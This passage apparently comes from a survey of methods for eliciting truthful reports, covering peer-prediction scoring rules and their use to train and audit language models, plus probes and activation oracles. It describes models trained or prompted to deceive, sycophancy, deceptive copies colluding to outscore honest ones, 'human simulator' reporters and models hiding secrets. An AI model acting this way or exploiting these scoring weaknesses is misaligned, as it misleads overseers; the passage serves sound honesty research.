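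A scoring rule needs something observable to score a report against. When nobody can observe the truth, the evaluator can use another person's report instead. If two people have tried the same product, one person's experience is evidence about what the other will say. The evaluator can use this connection to elicit each person's private signal, the information that only that person has.

### Why paying for agreement fails

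Simply paying people when their reports agree gives them the wrong incentive, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Suppose a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so if she is paid for agreeing with that buyer, she will not report her own bad experience.

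In their numerical example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Each buyer has an 85% chance of liking a good product and a 45% chance of liking a poor one, so 65% of buyers like a product on average. A buyer who dislikes hers gives it a probability of 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.214, of being good. Her probability that the next buyer will like it is therefore

0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54

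If the evaluator pays $1 for agreement, she expects 54 cents for reporting "like" and 46 cents for reporting "dislike". She therefore expects to earn more by hiding her minority view, even though her own experience has made her more pessimistic.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues' solution is to work out what a buyer's report implies about the next buyer's report, and to score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she reports "like", the evaluator calculates a 71% chance that the next buyer will like the product too. If she reports "dislike", the chance is 54%. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who disliked the product faces these scores:

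| Report | Forecast that the next buyer likes it | Score if the next buyer reports "like" | Score if the next buyer reports "dislike" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |
| "Dislike" | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |

She now does better by telling the truth. The rule is strictly proper, so her expected score is highest when the forecast matches her real belief, and the evaluator produces that forecast only if she reports her real experience. She doesn't need to calculate anything, but she has to trust the evaluator's calculation and expect the next buyer to be honest.

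The argument works for any strictly proper rule, as long as different private signals lead to different forecasts of the peer's report. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and prove that it fails only by coincidence in their model. The condition also explains why the method is compatible with the theorem of Azrieli and colleagues, under which a score can elicit only what follows from a person's probabilities for the data. Here the data are the next buyer's report, and the first buyer's experience can be worked out from her forecast of that report. If she notices a defect that has no bearing on what other buyers will say, no score based on their reports can give her a reason to mention it.

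The evaluator can also pay people enough to make effort worthwhile. In the example, a buyer who tries the product and reports honestly scores about −0.632 on average, while one who reports "like" without trying it scores about −0.656. If trying the product costs the buyer the equivalent of $1, the evaluator must pay at least $42 per point for her to be better off trying it.

### What the evaluator has to know

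To turn reports into forecasts, the evaluator must know the common prior, the probabilities that everyone assigned before trying the product. In the example, these are the 50% chance that the product is good and the 85% and 45% chances that a buyer will like it.

Suppose one buyer has private reasons to think the product is 80% likely to be good. After a bad experience, she still believes there is a 66% chance that the next buyer will like it. The evaluator will assign her a forecast of 71% if she reports "like" and 54% if she reports "dislike". Because 71% is closer to her actual belief, reporting "like" gives her a higher expected score (−0.65 compared with −0.67), so she has a reason to lie.

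Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and letting people report any other relevant information separately, ideally before they try the product. This works less well when someone knows what her peer is likely to say for reasons unrelated to her own experience. They cite Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", in which an employee has her own view of a business decision and also a hint of what her boss will think. No scoring function can separate her view from the hint, so her report partly reflects what she expects the boss to say, much as a human simulator's report does. Miller and colleagues recommend asking each person about enough aspects of the subject that nothing else she knows would help predict the next report.

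### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that works even if the evaluator doesn't know the prior. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Her score has two parts, which Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write as follows for a respondent who gives answer k:

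- Information score: log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)
- Prediction score: Σ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ), summed over all answers j

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The information score is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is a logarithmic score for her forecast of the other answers, so she does best by predicting honestly.

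Suppose that 60% of respondents answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". Those who answer "yes" predict that 78% will do so, and those who answer "no" predict 60%. The geometric-mean predictions are then about 0.70 for "yes" and 0.28 for "no". (Geometric means need not add up to 1.) The information scores, using natural logarithms, are

- "Yes": log(0.60 / 0.70) ≈ −0.15
- "No": log(0.40 / 0.28) ≈ +0.36

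"No" is the less common answer, but it scores higher because it is more common than people predicted. Those who answered "no" also predicted the shares exactly, so their prediction score is 0, while the others score about −0.08.

A respondent has to choose her answer before she knows which answer will be surprisingly common. Prelec realized that an honest respondent should expect her own answer to be. Her own experience is evidence that such experiences are common, and people who had a different experience lack that evidence. In the product example, buyers who dislike the product expect 46% of buyers to dislike it, while those who like it expect only 29% to. A buyer who dislikes it therefore thinks the average prediction of how many buyers dislike it will be too low.

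With a large number of honest buyers, she faces the following possibilities:

| | If the product is good | If the product is poor | Her expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who dislike it | 15% | 55% | 46% |
| Geometric-mean prediction of that share | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| Information score for "dislike" | −0.73 | +0.38 | +0.15 |
| Information score for "like" | +0.22 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

Honesty also pays for a buyer who likes the product, who expects +0.04 for saying so and −0.34 for lying.

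The general proof shows that the information score contains a logarithmic scoring rule. Write w for the true shares of the answers in a large population, and Pr(k | j) for the share of answer k that an honest respondent with answer j predicts. By Bayes' rule,

wₖ / Pr(k | j) = p(w | j, k) / p(w | j)

where p(w | j, k) is the probability of the shares w for someone who has learned of one respondent with answer j and another with answer k. The information score for answer k is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the answers j of all respondents. The respondent's report affects only the top of the ratio. That part is the logarithmic score of a forecast of w which combines her reported answer with the answer of a randomly chosen peer. She wants this forecast to match what she would believe if she knew that peer's answer, so she reports her real one.

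This proof assumes that respondents share a prior, which the evaluator need not know, that the other respondents are honest, and that the population is large. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests of the method on people, mostly with questionnaires that asked whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could tell when participants were exaggerating. The scores heavily penalized claims to recognize the nonexistent items, and participants were more truthful when their pay depended on the scores.

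### Groups as small as three

The original serum can fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents, two of whom are honest. The third expects a score of −0.45 if she is honest and about +0.30 if she lies about her answer. Her score also has no lower limit if she predicts that everyone or no one will give a particular answer.

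The robust version of Bayesian truth serum works for any group of three or more, but only for questions with two answers. To score one buyer's answer, the evaluator takes a second buyer's prediction y of the share who will like the product and sets δ to the smaller of y and 1 − y. The evaluator raises y by δ if the first buyer reports "like" and lowers it by δ if she reports "dislike", then scores the adjusted prediction against a third buyer's answer using the quadratic rule. The evaluator scores the first buyer's own prediction separately, also with the quadratic rule.

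Suppose the first buyer dislikes the product and the second likes it. The second predicts that 71% will like it, so δ is 0.29. If the first buyer reports "dislike", the prediction falls by δ to 42%, and if she reports "like", it rises by δ to 100%. If she also knew the second buyer's experience, she would estimate 59%, which is closer to 42%. The quadratic rule penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from her belief, so she prefers the honest report. The same holds whatever the second buyer's experience was, because learning that someone disliked the product always lowers the estimate.

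Researchers have since extended this guarantee to questions with more than two answers. Frongillo and Waggoner also describe a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu published in 2023. It is inspired by the serum and needs only three people, who each answer a single question.

### Using many similar questions

An evaluator who asks many similar questions can learn from the reports how often people agree by chance, so she doesn't need to know the prior or ask for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013. Their basic idea is to reward two raters when their reports on the same product match and penalize them when their reports on different products match. In the example, two honest raters' reports match 62.5% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so each rater gains 0.08 on average. If both always report "like", their reports match every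 time in both cases and they gain nothing.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) states that this mechanism needs only two questions, but each must have two possible answers, and the raters' honest answers must be positively correlated. People with opposite tastes violate the correlation condition.

A more general approach, from Kong and Schoenebeck, is to pay each rater the mutual information between her reports and her peer's, which is how much knowing one set of reports reduces uncertainty about the other. A rater cannot increase it by randomly distorting her reports or ignoring some of what she saw. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks (2021)* calls such a mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty maximizes a rater's expected pay whatever the others do, and that it pays strictly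 more than uninformative reports if she believes the others are honest. The second requirement rules out a flat fee. But no formula applied to a fixed number of reports gives exactly the right mutual information on average, so the exact guarantee would take infinitely many questions.

Kong's 2019 mechanism avoids this problem by using a determinant in place of the usual measure. For questions with two answers, it needs four products, which the evaluator divides into two pairs. A pair scores +1 if both raters like the same product and dislike the other, −1 if each likes the product that the other dislikes, and 0 if either rater gives both products the same rating. The evaluator multiplies the scores of the two pairs and pays each rater the result.

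To see why honesty pays, put the probabilities of the raters' honest reports in a table:

| | Second rater likes it | Second rater dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater likes it** | 0.4625 | 0.1875 |
| **First rater dislikes it** | 0.1875 | 0.1625 |

The determinant is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. A pair's expected score is twice the determinant, or 0.08, so the expected payment is 0.08² = 0.0064. If the first rater reports "like" after half of her bad experiences, the determinant halves and the expected payment falls to a quarter of its value, 0.0016. If she always reports "like", the determinant and the expected payment are both zero.

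In general, each rater's strategy multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, and honesty multiplies it by 1. The payment depends on the square of the determinant, so a rater can't gain by lying, whatever the other rater does. Raters with opposite tastes can also earn money, because the square of a negative determinant is positive.

These guarantees assume that the questions are independent and a priori similar, and that each rater uses the same strategy on every question. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) cites a newer result that relaxes the second assumption. If the other raters each use the same strategy on every question, honesty is still a best response for a rater whose report on one question can depend on what she saw on the others.

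The 2026 paper also proves that some limits of the determinant mechanism are unavoidable. If a question has n possible answers, any mechanism with this strong guarantee needs at least 2n questions to pay anything on average, so a five-star rating needs ten questions. If one rater gives stars and the other answers yes or no, the star rater's expected payment must be zero. With three or more possible answers, the determinant can also be zero even when two raters' reports are related, and honest, informative reports then earn nothing.

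### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

These mechanisms reward people for reports that are informative about other reports. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) instead try to give each respondent the score they would have received if the evaluator had known the truth. They ask for probabilities and use a randomly chosen peer's report in place of the true answer. They correct for errors in that report as Liu and Chen did for a noisy observation with known error rates, except that the evaluator must estimate the error rates from other people's reports.

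In the formula for the corrected score, the peer's "yes" or "no" replaces the camera footage. The error rate a is now the chance that the peer says "no" when the true answer is yes, and b is the chance that he says "yes" when the true answer is no.

To estimate a and b, the evaluator counts how often one, two and three randomly chosen peers say "yes" to the same question. If p is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, the expected frequencies are

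- One peer says "yes": p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b
- Two peers both say "yes": p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)b²
- Three peers all say "yes": p(1 − a)³ + (1 − p)b³

Suppose these frequencies are 0.69, 0.579 and 0.5127. The three equations have two solutions. In one, the true answer is yes for 70% of the questions, and peers say "yes" to 90% of those and 20% of the rest, so a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. In the other, the true answer is yes for 30% of the questions, and peers say "yes" to 20% of those and 90% of the rest. The evaluator can choose between them if she knows whether yes is the true answer more than half the time.

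With enough questions and respondents, a respondent's expected score approaches the score the original rule would give her using the true answers. Honesty is then her best strategy whatever consistent strategies the others use, as long as their average report is informative. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that its scores reflected forecasters' actual accuracy better than those of other peer-prediction mechanisms.

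The estimates are valid only if the respondents' signals are independent once the true answer is given. If two peers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they watched the same doctored footage, they will agree more often than the equations allow for, and the evaluator will misjudge their error rates. Liu and colleagues say that if respondents can use side information to coordinate, no mechanism without access to the truth can elicit truthful predictions.

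### Other ways for everyone to get paid

Miller and colleagues, like Prelec, prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each respondent does best by being honest if she expects the others to be. But there can be other equilibria. Suppose that every buyer in Miller and colleagues' example reports "like" whatever her experience. Each scores −0.34 and would score −0.62 if she alone switched to "dislike", so nobody has a reason to change. The evaluator learns nothing from these reports, but they score higher than honest reports, which average −0.63.

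Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each buyer's peer at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder. The evaluator can also subtract another buyer's score from each payment so that the payments add up to zero and collusion can't benefit everyone. These measures discourage collusion, but buyers may still settle on an uninformative equilibrium. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one.

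Later mechanisms are therefore designed to make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium. Under the determinant mechanism, a group that always reports "like" earns nothing, while honest raters have a positive expected payment. Bayesian truth serum gives a weaker guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a large group can't raise its expected information score above the honest level by agreeing on a rule for answering. But if the prediction score has the same weight as the information score, the total scores always add up to zero, so honest respondents earn no more on average than a group in which everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will.

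Even when no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, another may pay the same. If all respondents swap "yes" and "no" in their answers and predictions, their scores under Bayesian truth serum don't change. Under the determinant mechanism, one rater who swaps her answers reverses the sign of the determinant, which leaves its square unchanged. Kong's 2026 paper gives a short proof that swapping answers doesn't change any expected payment that distortion can't increase. Swapping the answers can't raise the expected payment, and neither can swapping them back, so the two expected payments must be equal.

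The two solutions to Liu and colleagues' equations show the same ambiguity. Honest respondents in a world where 70% of the true answers are yes can produce exactly the same reports as respondents who invert their answers in a world where 30% are yes. Without outside information, the evaluator can't tell which world she is in. Inverted reports contain the same information as honest ones, so an evaluator who learns the true answers to a few questions can usually detect the inversion and reverse it. She can't recover the true answers from a group that always says "yes", because its reports contain no information about them.

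## Peer prediction applied to language models

Economists designed peer prediction to pay people, but developers can use the same scores to train or rank language models. Models can answer thousands of similar questions cheaply, and copies of one model come closer to sharing a prior than people do. The experiments date from 2024 to 2026, and most use small open-weight models.

### Sources, targets and experts

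Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the three-person mechanism of Schoenebeck and Yu. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The evaluator takes two of them at a time, a source and a target, and shows their answers to another model, the expert. The expert calculates how probable the target's answer is with and without the source's answer to go on. The source then scores

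log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Every participant acts as a source for every other, and a participant's final score is its average over these rounds. Language models assign a probability to any text, so the method works for long answers. Most answers in the experiments were 300–1,000 words long, including the reasoning.

The second term doesn't depend on what the source reports, so the incentives are the same as under the logarithmic rule of Miller and colleagues. The term only sets the score of an uninformative answer to zero. With it, a buyer who dislikes the product in their example would expect a score of +0.03 for saying so and −0.04 for lying.

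If the participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. Models trained on different data may have different priors, so Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for priors drawn independently from one population. With enough participants n and experts m, a participant can gain at most ε by lying when the others are honest. The theorem requires both numbers to be at least

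(16(I + L) / ε) · log((I + L) / ε + |A| / δ)

Here I limits how much one answer can change the log-probability of another, L limits how much two models' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,000 characters, it gives more than a million. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer models, but the theorem doesn't show this.

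### Undoing deceptive training

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing benchmarks, turned them all into open-ended questions and set the known answers aside.

Four copies of Llama answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth their size. The damaged model then trained on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, learning to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The same training with ratings from a model judge restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

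The damaged model still had most of the knowledge it had learned to misreport, so this is a real case of getting a model to report what it knows. But three of the four copies that supplied the answers were not instructed to deceive. The expert had to recognize the one that was, and the damaged model could then learn from the others' normal answers.

### Small experts and model judges

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones. They prompted some copies of participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters to deceive, and compared peer prediction with model judges from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened.

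They attribute this surprising pattern to how much the expert relies on the source. A capable expert can predict the target's answer largely by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading one does more harm to the expert's prediction and to the source's score.

The pattern has exceptions. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model higher on 79% of questions. But a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions with the same 7-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% with participants much smaller than itself.

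Another experiment measured how well the scores tracked whether an answer was correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
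| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area, the correlation was about 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

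They recommend trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This makes sense when those questions resemble the ones that matter. For hidden facts, developers would have to assume that an expert chosen on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones. Computing time is not a major obstacle, since an evaluation with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert took 20–80 GPU hours, compared with 10–30 for a judge of the same size rating one model.

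### When most of the participants deceive

The theorems cover a single participant deviating from honesty, and Qiu and colleagues name collusion as an open problem. In an appendix, they vary the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored above two deceivers, and the results with three were mixed.

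They also compared each copy's score with what it would have earned if it alone had switched to deception. With the smaller expert, honesty earned more overall in every mix, even when three of the four copies were deceptive. This comparison matters more for training because a reward changes a model's behavior by making one of its possible answers score better than another.

To test whether the method simply rewards similar answers, the researchers used three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and small experts still did well. They could also identify from its scores a model that had learned to mislead people after other researchers trained it on human feedback in the ordinary way. The participants didn't train together against the score in any of these tests, so the tests can't show whether models would learn to collude for a higher reward.

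### Bayesian truth serum against flattery

Mytsyk and colleagues use Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when its own judgement differs. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a remark from a user. One question is whether you should tilt your head back during a nosebleed, and the user says that he always does. The researchers count a flip when the remark changes the model's answer.

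They trained SmolLM3-3B with a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt, in this case 64, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The serum scored the answers without using any correct answers. Each answer came with a prediction of how many people on Earth would answer "true", but the serum compared that prediction with the 64 sampled answers. On 100 test questions, flips fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the remark present rose from 80% to 93%.

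The researchers prove that in a large group, an honest answer scores higher on average across questions than one that follows the user, though the reverse can happen on a particular question. Suppose 90% of the group agree with the user but the group's predictions put that share at 50%. Agreeing then gets an information score of log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ +0.59, while disagreeing gets log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −1.61. The prediction score removes this advantage over time by training the model to predict 90%. In four of the five runs that used one or both parts of the serum, flips rose at first and then fell, as one would expect if the predictions needed time to become accurate.

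Mytsyk and colleagues tried other rewards on the same questions. The table gives changes in percentage points when the trained model had to give an answer without a prediction.

| Reward | Flips | Accuracy with the remark present |
|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Information score counted double | −14 | +12 |
| Prediction score counted double | −21 | +16 |
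| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust serum with a fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

Without the prediction score, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, as in training, the model looked much less sycophantic, because a model that always answers "true" never changes its answer. Its accuracy of about 50% showed that it had collapsed.

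The prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full serum, even though it doesn't depend on the answer that a sample gives. Nobody knows why, and neither of two possible explanations was tested. The prompt described a reward that the model would earn for answers more common than expected, and this description alone may have discouraged agreement. Samples that gave the majority answer may also have predicted the group more accurately.

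The robust serum made sycophancy worse and peer truth serum reduced it, even though the robust serum has the stronger guarantee, that honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more. Peer truth serum rewards an answer for matching another, and the reward is larger when that answer has been rare in the past. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy. The robust serum has no such reward, so it doesn't penalize a group that drifts towards the user's view. But it also scores each answer against only two others, which makes its reward much noisier, and that alone could explain the failure. Either way, a proof that honesty is an equilibrium is weak evidence of where training from a given starting point will end up.

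The effect was weaker on other models. Flips fell by 9 points on Phi-3, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose a version of the model by hand, because the automatically chosen version had collapsed. On Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, flips rose by 1 to 3 points, which is within chance. Qwen flipped only 10% of the time before training. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position for longer after training, and the increase was significant for three of them. The researchers ran each configuration once.

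Ordinary training on questions labeled with correct answers and paired with invented user opinions cut flips to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation the serum used. The serum is useful mainly where there are no labels, and its effect on truth in those cases is uncertain. After training with the serum, the model's accuracy without the user's remark fell by 2 points. The training brought the answers given under pressure closer to those the model already gave without pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues state that the reward would preserve a mistaken belief. If all 64 samples give the same answer and predict it with certainty, every reward is zero and training changes nothing, whether the answer is true or false.

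### Peer elicitation games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one 7-billion-parameter model, the generator, produces answers, and three models of about the same size, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. Kong's determinant mechanism rewards each discriminator according to how its judgements relate to the others' over a batch of eight questions. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities that each discriminator gives to "correct" and "incorrect" to raise its expected reward, without changing any model's weights. After ten rounds, the discriminators' majority vote determines the final judgement of each answer.

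The vote was right on 87.0% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 70.7% of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The best of four other ways of using the models scored 78.0% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the game raised accuracy from 18.1% to 22.5%, which is still below the score of about 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The individual discriminators changed in a revealing way.

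| Discriminator | ARC-Challenge before | ARC-Challenge after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 82.9% | 85.0% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 57.2% | 86.2% | 42.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 59.8% | 86.0% | 46.2% | 68.7% |

Two weak discriminators became as accurate as the strong one during the game. The game would have changed nothing if the discriminators had started out honest and the mechanism had kept them honest. Chen and colleagues say both that the game draws out latent abilities and that the models learn from their peers.

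The payment formula favors the second explanation. Suppose half of the batch contains four answers, and a peer gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, an average of 0.55. As long as the two models agree more than chance on the other half, a discriminator increases its expected payment by raising its probabilities for the two answers above the peer's average and lowering them for the two below it, regardless of its own initial estimates. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that a discriminator applies one reporting rule to every question, but the algorithm can adjust the report on each question separately.

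Pooling judgements this way helps when the peers are right more often than not. The guarantees assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth, and that their behavior stays close to a truthful starting point. One discriminator was the same model as the generator, so independence is doubtful even here. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to factual questions.

### Scoring free text

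The formula that Qiu and colleagues use for sources also estimates mutual information when an evaluator averages it over many pairs of texts. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used it to score reviews of research papers by how well they helped a language model predict another person's review. They first had a model rewrite every review in a uniform style so shared phrasing would not count as shared information. On student reviews, the scores correlated at 0.43 with an instructor's grades, or 0.48 when the model also saw a summary of the work under review. A GPT-4o judge reached 0.54, but padding a review with empty sentences raised the judge's scores and not the mutual-information scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, ran 30 tests like the padding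 test, with more kinds of manipulation. Model judges agreed best with human ratings but failed 18 to 26 of the tests, while the 2024 score failed 7 and a new score failed none. The new score breaks the other text into separate claims and checks whether the candidate supports them more than it supports claims from an unrelated text. No test involved a model that searched for ways to raise its score. The method also needs original human writing to compare with, because if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's text, GPT-4o might get the top score.

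### Facts that only the model knows

The researchers could measure the effect on truthfulness because they knew the answers to their questions and had only set them aside. In nearly every test they also introduced the deception or the pressure themselves. None of the experiments includes a fact that the model knows but well-informed people would get wrong, so a human simulator would do well on all these questions.

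In the vault example, peer prediction would need several models that know about the theft. Suppose several copies of the AI always know where the diamond is and what people would conclude from the footage. In half of cases the footage shows an obvious theft. In the other half it looks normal, but in 10% of those cases a thief has put up a picture and taken the diamond. The table shows each copy's average score under Qiu and colleagues' method (in natural logarithms), if all copies behave alike and the expert has learned how their answers are related.

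| | Expert that can't interpret the footage | Expert that can |
|---|---|---|
| All copies say where the diamond is | 0.688 | 0.163 |
| All copies say what people would conclude | 0.693 | 0 |

When the expert can't interpret the footage, human simulators score slightly higher than honest reporters, because their answers are split evenly and so are harder to guess in advance. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, since the theorem considers only lies that distort a participant's own answer, and a human simulator reports something else that it knows. The small experts that worked best in the experiments could be a poor choice here, since they may be unable to interpret the footage.

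An expert that can interpret the footage already knows what human simulators will say, so they receive no reward, while honest copies still receive some for revealing hidden thefts. This is the most promising case for peer prediction, but it only helps if enough copies are honest to begin with. When all the other copies follow the footage, a copy that reports a hidden theft doesn't help the expert predict their answers, so it receives no reward, just as if it had said the diamond was there.

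## Reading internal states and modelling hidden facts explicitly

Peer prediction scores only models' answers, so it can't help when every copy of the vault AI bases its answer on the footage. But developers can record the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The trusting and suspicious forecasters gave the same forecast for the footage, but if they were neural networks, some of their internal numbers would have to differ. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only feedback based on behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that read these numbers.

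Another approach is to build a predictor with explicit variables for hidden facts and train it to estimate how likely each fact is to be true.

### Probes

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. These lists are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation h:

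Pr(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Researchers leave the model unchanged and choose the weights w and the constant b that best fit examples with known answers. A probe this simple can only pick up what the model has already computed, which is an advantage over a reporter that could learn from scratch to simulate what a person would conclude from the footage.

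Probes also take little compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is earning reward by cheating instead of doing its task.

However, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, so their results depend on carefully chosen data. Suppose the vault AI's activations contain one signal for whether the diamond is there and another for whether the footage shows it. On ordinary days the two signals always agree, so a probe can fit the labels using either or both. If training favors the smallest weights that fit, the probe relies more on the stronger signal. The table shows such a probe's outputs, assuming it gives 98% on ordinary days when the diamond is there.

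| Strength of the footage signal compared with the diamond signal | Reported chance that the diamond is there during the picture trick |
|---|---|
| Three times as strong | 96% |
| Equally strong | 50% |
| One third as strong | 4% |

The first probe behaves like a human simulator and the last like a direct reporter, yet all three are equally accurate on ordinary days.

### Looking for consistency

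In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without using any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe gives the first a probability p⁺ of being true and the second p⁻. Training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

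The probe is trained without human labels, so it can't learn to imitate them. But truth is not the only consistent property. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 when the question has the feature, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, has zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in 2023 and showed that it matters in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the method often detected which word was present instead of the right answer. When the prompts mentioned a character's opinion, it could detect that opinion instead. What people would conclude about the diamond is also a consistent yes-or-no feature. Even if the method finds the truth, it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Several peer-prediction methods have the same ambiguity.

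### Activation oracles

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h:

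h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as the oracle's own.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the examined model had received, such as what tone to use. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. These prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

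The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had been separately trained to keep a secret. One group of models gave users hints about a word but never said it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On another model, which followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The best method that didn't read activations was getting the model to continue a sentence such as "The secret is..." The oracles matched or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

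These results are encouraging because the oracles' training had included no activations from models with planted secrets. What they learned from ordinary text had to generalize to information stored in a model's weights. But 21% is a low success rate for a tool meant to detect concealment. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles are often wrong, and usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

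### Translating activations into text

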